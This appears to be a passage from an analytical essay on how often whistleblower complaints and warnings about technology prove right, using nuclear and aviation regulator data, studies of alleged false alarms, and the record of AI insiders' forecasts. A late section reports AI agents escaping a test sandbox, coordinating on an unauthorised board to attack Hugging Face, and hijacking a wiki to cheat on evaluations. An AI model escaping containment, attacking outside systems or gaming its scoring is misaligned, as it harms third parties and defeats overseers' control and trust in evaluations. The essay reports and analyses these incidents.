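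We can calculate a separate rate for reactors from two NRC tables that list allegations by site. *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* counts allegations from everyone outside the agency, and *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* counts those in which the NRC had confirmed at least one concern by January 2026. The totals below are for operating reactors.

| Year received | Allegations (approximate) | Substantiated by January 2026 | Share |
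|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 170 | 30 | 18% |
| 2023 | 190 | 50 | 26% |
| 2024 | 170 | 22 | 13% |
| Total | 530 | 102 | 19% |

An allegation counts as upheld if any one of its concerns is upheld, so the share for allegations should be higher than the share for concerns. If each concern independently had a 22% chance of being upheld, an allegation containing two would have a 39% chance. The actual share for allegations is slightly lower than 22%. The NRC may have used the two words loosely, because elsewhere its report gives yearly shares for reactor "allegations" of 18% to 26%, with the highest in 2023, as in the table.

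Counts for the newest years are incomplete because some investigations take up to a year. By January 2026, the NRC had substantiated only 15 allegations from 2025. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*, which runs to June 2026, includes only substantiated allegations that led to regulatory action, such as a violation or an order. It still contains 129 cases since the start of 2022, compared with 117 in the January table, so the NRC substantiated at least 12 more after the January table.

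Those 129 cases are 17.5% of the 737 allegations received up to June 2026. About 19% of allegations from 2022 to 2024 led to regulatory action, the same share as were substantiated. No site has fewer cases in the table of regulatory actions than in the earlier table of all substantiated allegations. Either the NRC acts on nearly every allegation it substantiates, or the two tables count the same thing. Either way, "substantiated" at the NRC may be almost as narrow as "violation" at the FAA.

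The NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* lists 482 allegations from insiders between 2022 and 2024, out of roughly 530 in total. Insiders here are current and former employees, contractors, and anonymous sources, whom the agency assumes work at the site. The NRC does not publish how many of the 482 it substantiated, but the rate was between 11% and 21%. The upper figure assumes that all 102 substantiated allegations came from insiders, and the lower figure assumes that the NRC substantiated every allegation from everyone else.

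Many of the workers complained about how their employer had treated them, and allegations of discrimination, meaning retaliation for raising safety concerns, were among the most common in 2024. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of that year's discrimination allegations, although most of those that merited investigation were still open. Among the closed cases in which the worker had presented a plausible claim, 83% ended because the worker withdrew the complaint, and those claims may still have been true.

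### Weak complaints or weak investigations

A low rate of upheld complaints could mean that most complainants are mistaken, or that investigators miss much of what is wrong. Suppose that a share v of complaints is true, and that investigators uphold a share s of the true complaints and a share f of the mistaken ones. The share they uphold is then

r = s × v + f × (1 − v).

If investigators almost never uphold a mistaken complaint, the share of complaints that are true is about the share upheld divided by the fraction of true complaints that investigators recognise. At the NRC's rate of 19%, about 19% of complaints would be true if investigators recognised every true one, 38% if they recognised half, and 76% if they recognised a quarter. The NRC's rate alone therefore doesn't show whether complainants are usually right.

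Whether a safety complaint is upheld can depend on whom investigators interview. Allegations about the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida rose from 4 in 2023 to 21 in 2024, and many concerned a "chilled" workplace, where people are afraid to raise safety problems. NRC inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that they felt free to speak. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns to their managers. The 12 interviews alone would have made the complaints look mistaken.

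Quad Cities in Illinois had a similar increase, from 3 allegations to 11. The NRC interviewed 179 people there and found that workers were comfortable raising concerns. By January 2026 it had substantiated 7 of the 21 allegations from 2024 about Saint Lucie and none of the 11 about Quad Cities. A surge of complaints is a good reason to send inspectors, even though they may not substantiate the complaints.

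Malone gives some evidence that the FAA misses real faults. The agency had closed investigations into unqualified workers and missing documents at aircraft factories, problems similar to those investigators suspect caused the panel blowout. But people noticed the resemblance after the accident. As with the 787 logbooks, we would need to know how many similar complaints concerned aircraft that flew safely.

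### When the judge has an interest in the answer

Investigators may also have an interest in rejecting a complaint. One of the officials who investigated Pollard's allegations ran Pollard's old office, so upholding them would have meant finding against that office.

The FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation* page describes the office as independent and reporting directly to the head of the agency. Tom Devine, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told Malone that he warns clients to avoid the programme "because it's a trap". Gregor replied that the law bars the FAA's administrator from blocking an investigation, and that the programme had become more independent since it left the chief counsel's office in 2012.

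In December 2020 a Senate committee questioned the office's impartiality, and the FAA's administrator asked for an outside review. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the office's investigative practices met professional standards. But the office's staff had kept no records to support their reviews of hotline investigations by other parts of the FAA, so the agency could not show that those reviews were thorough, and the reliability of the results is unknown.

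Complaints about the FAA's own leaders create a more direct conflict of interest. In January 2024 the US Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures from federal employees, asked the transportation secretary to investigate an allegation of gross mismanagement by FAA leadership. The department passed the case to the FAA, whose Office of Audit and Evaluation investigated it (FAA, 2024).

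However, organizations that judge complaints about their own conduct do sometimes uphold them. The four near-identical complaints that the FAA upheld in 2022 accused its own officials of overlooking serious safety problems at an airline.

Figures from the Special Counsel are a better test. Between 2007 and May 2012 it received 89 disclosures about aviation safety from FAA employees. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that it referred 44 to the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent, and that investigators substantiated 39 of those. That is 89% of the referred disclosures, or 44% of all disclosures if none of the others would have held up. The substantiated disclosures included badly installed night-vision systems on ambulance helicopters, according to AVweb's *FAA Needs To Heed Whistleblowers*.

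The high rate partly reflects selection, because the Special Counsel had already set aside the weaker cases. By law, it must refer a disclosure if it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing. The complainants were also government staff, many of them with direct access to the evidence. Still, the department confirmed most of the complaints even though it had an interest in rejecting them. Outside scrutiny may have helped, since the Special Counsel reports to the president and Congress on how agencies respond. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Calls for Stronger DOT Oversight of Airline Safety* (2012) criticized the department for repeatedly delaying action on the alerts.

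An agency can also confirm a whistleblower's facts but deny that they show a danger. In 2026 the Special Counsel told the president and Congress about long delays in the FAA's medical reviews of pilots and other aviation personnel (U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Whistleblower Disclosure Highlights FAA Medical Certification Backlogs and Airspace Safety Concerns*, 2026). The whistleblower alleged that about 1,200 people who might not have been fit to fly held medical certificates. The FAA concluded that there was no safety risk but greatly increased its staff. AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes* quotes the Special Counsel's chief counsel, who did not find the FAA's safety conclusion reasonable. A table that recorded only whether complaints were substantiated would omit this disagreement.

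Companies have an even stronger interest than regulators in rejecting complaints. Boeing told Malone that several years of investigations had found none of the public whistleblowers' claims about aircraft safety to be valid, although some had led to improvements in its factories. An expert panel that reported to Congress found that under Boeing's internal reporting programme, managers sometimes investigated complaints against themselves. We should give little weight to a company's rejection of a complaint unless the company lets outsiders examine the evidence.

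The best way to estimate how many true complaints investigators miss would be to have an independent team reinvestigate a random sample of rejected ones. A 2024 law requires a peer review of the FAA's office, according to *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers* (Schweller, 2025). The reviewers could produce such an estimate if they reopen closed cases as well as check procedures.

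### What the rates can tell us about people who resign

These records are most relevant to AI insiders who make specific claims about what their company is doing now. If an employee alleges that managers skipped a required safety test, someone with access to the files can check. Judging by the nuclear and aviation figures, such a claim deserves an investigation, but nobody should assume beforehand that it is true. AI companies have fewer binding safety rules than airlines or nuclear plants, so investigators would need to ask whether the practice was dangerous as well as whether it broke a rule.

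The figures tell us much less about forecasts of catastrophe, because neither regulator publishes a separate success rate for predictions of disaster.

Few of the people in these records are defectors. Many in the FAA's 2022 report said their employer had fired or suspended them, and others still had their jobs. Some people who quit are never counted. Santiago Paredes, a quality inspector, quit the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems because he feared that known defects would cause a crash. Malone reports that he distrusted the FAA's programme and instead took his evidence to federal investigators through a shareholder lawsuit.

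We don't know whether defectors have their complaints upheld more or less often than ordinary complainants. Someone who gives up a salary has a good reason to check the facts first, which should raise the rate. But people who resign in public often make broader claims than someone reporting a missing signature, and broad claims are harder to get right. The regulators could investigate this by recording whether each complainant had resigned, been dismissed or stayed, and comparing the results.

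Even a reliable figure for the share of complaints upheld would not give us a likelihood ratio, because these records cover only the places where somebody complained. Regulators could collect the missing data by inspecting similar places chosen at random and comparing how often they find violations there with how often they confirm them after a complaint.

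## Lists of false alarms and what checking them shows

No regulator keeps a log of forecasts that a new technology will end in catastrophe, so people who doubt such forecasts about AI have turned to history, and usually list scares that came to nothing. Like supporters of AI insiders, who choose precedents that came true, these sceptics are selecting cases by their outcome.

### The argument from past scares

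Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, made the sceptics' argument in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He linked "the fear that technology of our own creation will rise up and destroy us" to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. He acknowledged that fire can burn down cities, but said it also kept people warm and made civilisation possible. He wrote, "Just because premodern man freaked out like this doesn't mean we have to."

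Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a longer list at the Munk Debate on AI the same year. "Socrates was against writing, he thought people are going to lose their memory," he said. He added that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, that the Ottoman Empire had banned it, and that people had believed nobody could breathe on a train travelling at 50 km/h. His opponent Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, argued that AI was different because it could design better versions of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. He pointed to Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper cuttings about the supposed dangers of new inventions.

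The investor Sarah Guo went further at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in 2024, claiming that people had once expected inventions such as electricity and the railway to end the world.

The idea behind these lists is sensible. Most people cannot judge the technical case about AI, but they can ask how often alarm about a new technology has been justified. If people panic about nearly every important invention, whether or not it is dangerous, then panic about AI is weak evidence of danger. The lists also prove that intelligent, sincere people can be badly wrong about a new technology. But like the lists of vindicated whistleblowers, they cannot show how often this happens, and sceptics need to know that before concluding that AI is probably safe.

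### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that passed a filter as if they were the whole group. Writing, printing, trains and computers are still common because people found them useful and safe enough to keep, while passenger airships and leaded petrol fell out of use because they proved too dangerous. Anyone who looks up past fears about familiar technologies will therefore find mostly fears that did not come true.

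If a technology caused human extinction, nobody would be left to add it to a list, so no list can include such a failure. Our survival so far is still some evidence about how dangerous technology is, because survivors can count near misses and disasters that fell short of extinction. It is weaker evidence than an unbroken record would normally be, and philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

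Some versions of the argument cite only one false alarm. In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to a thread on X arguing that people had once worried about coffee, that coffee had turned out to be fine, and that AI would too. In his essay, "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument", he pointed out that people had worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which all did great harm. To argue from the history of panics, someone would have to show that people panic needlessly more often than they ignore real dangers. Alexander thought showing this was "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'".

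He also explained why it matters how someone found an example. Imagine two histories, each with 100 alarms about new technologies. In one, 90 were false, and in the other only ten were. If we picked an alarm at random and it was false, that would favour the first history by 9 to 1. But someone who goes looking for five false alarms will find them in either history, so finding them favours neither.

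Alexander admitted that people on his own side do the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions as impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. But Alexander noted that experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

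Before asking whether a list of false alarms is representative, we should check whether the alarms on it were false, because some were not. According to Astral Codex Ten, the old fear about coffee was that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people who met in them did help bring about the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. New Yorkers who feared electricity in 1889 had just seen a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, die in the wires above their street.

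### Checking 88 alleged false alarms

The most thorough check came out of a debate over the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should sometimes act against a suspected danger before they have proof of it. Critics say the principle leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. To find out how often this had happened, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged cases of needless regulation in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Two of the three revised the work for the European Environment Agency in 2013. The agency's earlier volume had covered only dangers that governments were slow to act on. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary but received no suitable ones.

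For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books, papers and websites for terms such as "health scares", "false alarms" and "over-regulation". They also interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the alleged false alarms came from a few books by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner then checked each one against the latest scientific reviews, starting with those by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then those by national agencies, and then individual papers.

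To count as a "regulatory false positive", a case had to involve regulatory action against a suspected risk, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real. If expert bodies disagreed, the researchers usually decided the case was not a false positive.

Adding up the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

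| Verdict | Cases | Reason for the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | People or nature were exposed to a genuine hazard | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Critics dismissed one hazard and overlooked another | Nuclear power |
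| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case met both conditions | Saccharin |

About a third of the alleged false alarms were therefore real dangers, including global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer. One of the main sources was *Facts Versus Fears* (1998), a booklet by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. Its subtitle describes it as a review of "the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". Hansen and Tickner cite it for 28 of the 88 cases, of which they judged only two to be false positives and six to be real risks.

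These figures measure how accurately people compile lists of false alarms, and they suggest that we should not take such lists on trust. They don't measure how often people who give warnings are right, because the researchers searched only for warnings that somebody had called false and would have missed any that everyone agreed were right. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", which are real dangers that regulators ignored. The agency had collected its ignored dangers by looking for them, so comparing the two collections cannot show which mistake is more common.

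### The four confirmed cases

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every new flu strain known to scientists had led to a major epidemic, and according to one theory, epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977. The government's flu experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

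No epidemic came, but the government vaccinated about 40 million people before reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, led it to stop in December. By then it had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Officials at the government's own disease agency had raised the alarm, so being insiders did not protect them from error. One of the agency's outside advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic appeared, which would probably have avoided most of the harm.

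In another of the four cases, the US Department of Agriculture expected southern corn leaf blight to devastate the 1971 harvest as it had the year before, so it had farmers plant more corn. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

The researchers judged these two warnings largely by what happened next. As with Camarda's warning about Artemis II, the outcome is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Hansen and Tickner themselves write that even in hindsight it is "not at all obvious" that vaccinating everyone was wrong. But there was some direct evidence against the alarm. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms.

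The other two cases are better examples of false alarms because the evidence concerns the danger itself. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, and American law required a warning label from 1977. Later research suggested that this mechanism does not apply to humans, and the government dropped the requirement.

Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon because animals that had eaten irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no new uses until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the research and concluded that food treated with doses below a set limit was safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner classify the warning about irradiation as a false positive only for people who eat the food, because they did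 not find similar evidence that irradiation is safe for the workers who carry it out.

### How the definition keeps the number low

The definition Hansen and colleagues used suits their question of whether governments regulate too much, but it is much less suitable for finding out how often warnings are wrong.

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of twelve children in The Lancet and suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and most of Wakefield's co-authors later withdrew their support for that interpretation, but many British parents had refused the vaccine in the meantime. The case is one of the clearest false alarms among the 88. It could not count as a false positive, however, because the definition requires regulation, and health agencies had gone on recommending the vaccine throughout. False alarms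 will therefore appear rarer under this definition when regulators are better at ignoring bad warnings.

The definition also makes it much harder to show that a warning was false than to leave it undecided. Proving that something is harmless can take decades. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Hansen and Tickner put mobile phones among the undecided cases because few studies had followed people who had used them for more than ten years.

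A danger could also count as real if it was much smaller than people had feared. In the 1980s, many people worried that acid rain would damage forests in general. A US government assessment in 1996 found that most forests were not known to have suffered, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner reasonably classed acid rain as a real risk. The most alarming predictions about forests would still fail in the scoring scheme used above for disputed warnings, because they overstated the size of the damage.

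Hansen and Tickner credited warnings about nuclear accidents for other problems with nuclear power. Critics had said that misplaced fear of accidents stopped the United States from building reactors. The researchers replied that accidents were a reasonable worry, but also that nuclear waste was dangerous and nuclear electricity expensive. Waste and cost are relevant to whether the country should have built more reactors, but they cannot vindicate someone who warned of a meltdown.

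Nitrites are an example of the opposite problem, a correct warning that critics called a scare. These preservatives protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American regulators decided not to ban nitrites, but in 1978 they required bacon producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Producers have since cut the nitrite left in cured meat to a fifth of its former level without weakening the protection against botulism. People found a real problem and fixed it, as they did with the worst Y2K faults.

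The list of verdicts makes it possible to recount the cases under looser definitions:

| Cases counted as false alarms | Number | Share of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| The four false positives | 4 | 5% |
| Those four and the MMR scare | 5 | 6% |
| The four and all 11 unregulated alarms | 15 | 17% |
| Those 15 and all 32 undecided cases | 47 | 53% |
| Everything except the 28 real risks | 60 | 68% |

Even the third row counts too many alarms as false, because some of the unregulated alarms were true. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that its maker stopped selling in 1974 after some users died of infections. The last two rows count risks as safe when harm had not been proven, which is unfair to the people who gave the warnings. The strict definition favors them just as much. Depending on the definition, the share of false alarms among the same 88 cases ranges from 5% to 68%,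 and most of that range comes from cases where the evidence was still unclear. Later research may have settled some of them.

### Cox's criticism

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analysis specialist Louis Anthony Cox argued that even the 28 risks classed as real were doubtful. He considered it an excellent idea to check whether precaution leads regulators to act on imaginary problems. But he thought the researchers had called many highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm.

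Cox listed several of their reasons that he considered inadequate. They had treated a company's contamination of its own product as a sign of real risk, which probably refers to benzene in Perrier bottled water. A company can contaminate its water without adding enough benzene to hurt anyone. They had taken regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the dangers of dioxin were real. In other cases they had treated a statistical association between a substance and a disease as proof that one caused the other. Cox argued that researchers using criteria like these could fail to find false positives even if there were many.

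The researchers published a response in the same issue of the journal. In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that judging scientific evidence is partly subjective and that other people might sort the cases slightly differently. They say they made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it, and that they remain confident in the main result because there are so many cases.

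Cox's criticism is strongest for cases such as the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which the list classes as a real risk although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. It has little force against second-hand smoke or the ozone layer. An uncertain risk also belongs in the undecided group rather than among the false alarms. Accepting all of Cox's points would therefore reduce the number of risks classed as real and widen the range of possible answers, but it would not by itself add to the four confirmed false positives.

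### A sample that did not start from the sceptics' lists

A fairer estimate needs warnings collected without regard to how they turned out. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to this in his 2004 book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (reviewed in *Resources*). He used 31 public controversies about health from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in 1977. With a generation of further research to draw on, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

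That is a precision of 58%. If the 31 cases were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. They were not quite random, because Lawless's team found more than 200 episodes in the news and picked 45 for close study without strict criteria. The list also includes only warnings that alarmed part of the public, so the figure does not cover warnings that nobody noticed.

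Mazur's judgements are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner cite his book for seven of their 88 alleged false alarms, and they classed none of the seven as a confirmed false positive. They called two of them, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, real risks.

Still, Mazur's figure is strong evidence against the idea that alarms about technology are nearly always false, and it is also a reason not to assume that a widely reported warning is true.

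Neither study can show whether insiders are more reliable than other people. Both mainly cover public warnings about health and the environment from scientists, officials, journalists and campaigners, few of whom had resigned from the organisation responsible. Nuclear power is an exception, since its critics included the General Electric engineers and Robert Pollard. Lawless's team also excluded mine disasters, other unsafe working conditions and transport accidents, the dangers employees are best placed to notice.

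According to Resources, Mazur found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in her 1962 book *Silent Spring* did not fit the pattern, because she wrote as a journalist and citizen soon after several other alarms. If the pattern holds for AI, an experiment that a company's researchers publish deserves more trust than a resignation statement that appears among many others, even if both come from the same person.

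## What AI insiders have claimed and how it has turned out

AI insiders have been making public claims for long enough to have a short track record. Some claims describe what a company is doing, and documents can settle those within days. Forecasts of how fast AI will improve take years to check, and nobody can usefully score a prediction of human extinction. A single success rate would mean little, so each type of claim should be judged separately.

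These are the claims that attracted attention, so they are not a random sample. But several people began tracking the main forecasts before anyone knew how they would turn out, which nobody did for Boisjoly's memo.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and its security

AI insiders were most clearly right about OpenAI's exit contract. In May 2024, news broke that the company was using departing employees' equity to stop them criticising it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers over former employees' shares. OpenAI withdrew the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, kept his equity after an outcry online and among OpenAI's staff, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

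The people who complained had the contract, so they could hardly be mistaken about what it said. Their success is a good reason to believe insiders about documents they were asked to sign, but a much weaker reason to believe their forecasts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about OpenAI's security is harder to judge. He worked on the company's team for keeping highly capable AI under control, and in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a harmless planning document and that the memo had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the memo played a part.

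In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. The break-in confirms that the company's security had a weakness. It is weaker evidence for Aschenbrenner's larger claim, because OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

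The newspaper placed the memo after the break-in, which would make it a response rather than a prediction. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wrote it a few weeks before "a major security incident" and sent it to board members after the incident. He did not say which incident he meant.

### The break-ins of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 was a better test of the earlier safety warnings. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, could hack. The agents escaped their supposedly isolated test environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

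OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scoring them. They also said that OpenAI withheld almost nothing that mattered to these conclusions.

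Anthropic announced at about the same time that its models had also broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had hijacked a communally edited German website earlier in the year and used it to cheat in tests.

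Aschenbrenner was worried about foreign spies stealing a model's files, whereas these agents got out and attacked a stranger's servers. Guarding the files does little to stop such an attack, although strict control of network traffic would help with both problems. His memo therefore deserves credit for saying that OpenAI's security was weak, but not for predicting this failure.

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 listed loss of control over autonomous AI systems as a risk, and an event of that general kind occurred in 2026. But the signatories gave no mechanism, size or date, and a warning that vague is likely to come true eventually, like a prediction in 1976 that some reactor somewhere would melt down.

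The closest match is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. By late 2025 in the story, the company's model is good at hacking because the training that teaches it to write code and browse the web also teaches it to break into computers. In staged tests, it sometimes hides evidence of its failures to get better ratings. The attack on Hugging Face involved both hacking skill and a willingness to cheat for a better score. *AI 2027* predicted both, but it did not predict that hundreds of agents would break into an outside company to study a scoring system.

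Even people who had studied such dangers for years did not expect the Hugging Face attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. By his account, the agents lacked the ambition to take over and did not see people as obstacles.

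Those are large omissions. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they already had instructions to break into something, and a sceptic can reasonably say they chose the wrong target. The incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their own agents, but weaker evidence that an agent with an ordinary job would attack anyone.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some errors. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He also predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022, and that AI propaganda would increase, which had not happened.

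Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he was not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo wrote the post before he joined OpenAI in 2022, so its success did not come from inside knowledge. Many people have posted forecasts about AI, and we hear about this one because it did well.

*AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was famous from its publication on 3 April 2025, before its predictions for 2027 could be checked. In the story, AI takes over programming and then research during 2027, and is far more intelligent than people by the end of the year. The authors later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year but their median estimates were somewhat later, which means they thought the real events would probably come later than in the story.

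In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026), two of AI 2027's authors compared their predictions for 2025 with the results. Here are some of the measures they used.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
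| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score had started at 72%, so its gain was only about a fifth of what was predicted. Overall, the authors judged that progress on things they could measure was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the nine months from April to December 2025 covered about six months of the story's progress. Slowing the whole story to that pace would move its leap from automated coding to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 they revised the pace to "more like 75%".

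The forecasters graded their own predictions, and several of their choices affected the score. Averaging all 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, but seven were about computing power, so they averaged by category and got a lower figure. They also reported two figures for progress in the length of coding task that AI could complete: 66% of the pace in their published graph, and 104% of the pace in a version that corrected an error in that graph.

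Two outsiders were kinder. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put reality only about one month behind the story at the end of September 2025, when a 65% pace would have put it about two months behind. In April 2026 an independent tracker, described in *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), sorted 53 predictions:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
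| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's author counts the first three rows as successes, which gives a success rate of 51%. The rate falls to 26% if only confirmed predictions count, and rises to 87% if the 22 emerging or untestable predictions are left out. He admires the scenario and wants to create a sense of urgency, so he isn't a neutral judge either. He noticed that most predictions about capabilities were late, while those about security and government were coming true early. For example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the model in the story did.

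The technology writer Ramez Naam gave a much harsher assessment in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in November 2026, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At Google, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent was 16 minutes, after adjustments in the models' favour. *AI 2027* had implied tasks more than 100 times as long. Naam acknowledged that *AI 2027* was forecasting performance on tidy test problems and had warned that real work might be harder. The forecast can therefore be roughly on schedule for test problems even though it is very far off for real work.

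How Kokotajlo compares with other forecasters depends on the period. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. Epoch AI discusses how to interpret this overestimate in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months to October 2026 and found that forecasters had mostly underestimated progress. Those with excellent records on world politics were the most pessimistic about AI, and AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promise within six months will take six to 18 months to arrive.

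Aschenbrenner published forecasts too, in his long essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* (2026) rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind. In *How did Leopold do?*, Jamie Harris had picked a different prediction as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner expected an AI company to have annualised revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the best figure was $60 billion. That is a serious error for an investor, though he was right that revenue would grow.

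Both men have therefore done better than a sceptic in 2024 would have expected, though usually by being early. None of this tests their main prediction, that AI systems will become more intelligent than people and that people may lose control of them.

### Claims that AI is speeding up AI research

By 2026, insiders were also claiming that AI was already accelerating its own development. Anthropic let METR examine this for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

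Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised mainly that others were surprised. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops". Outsiders had been too sceptical; Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

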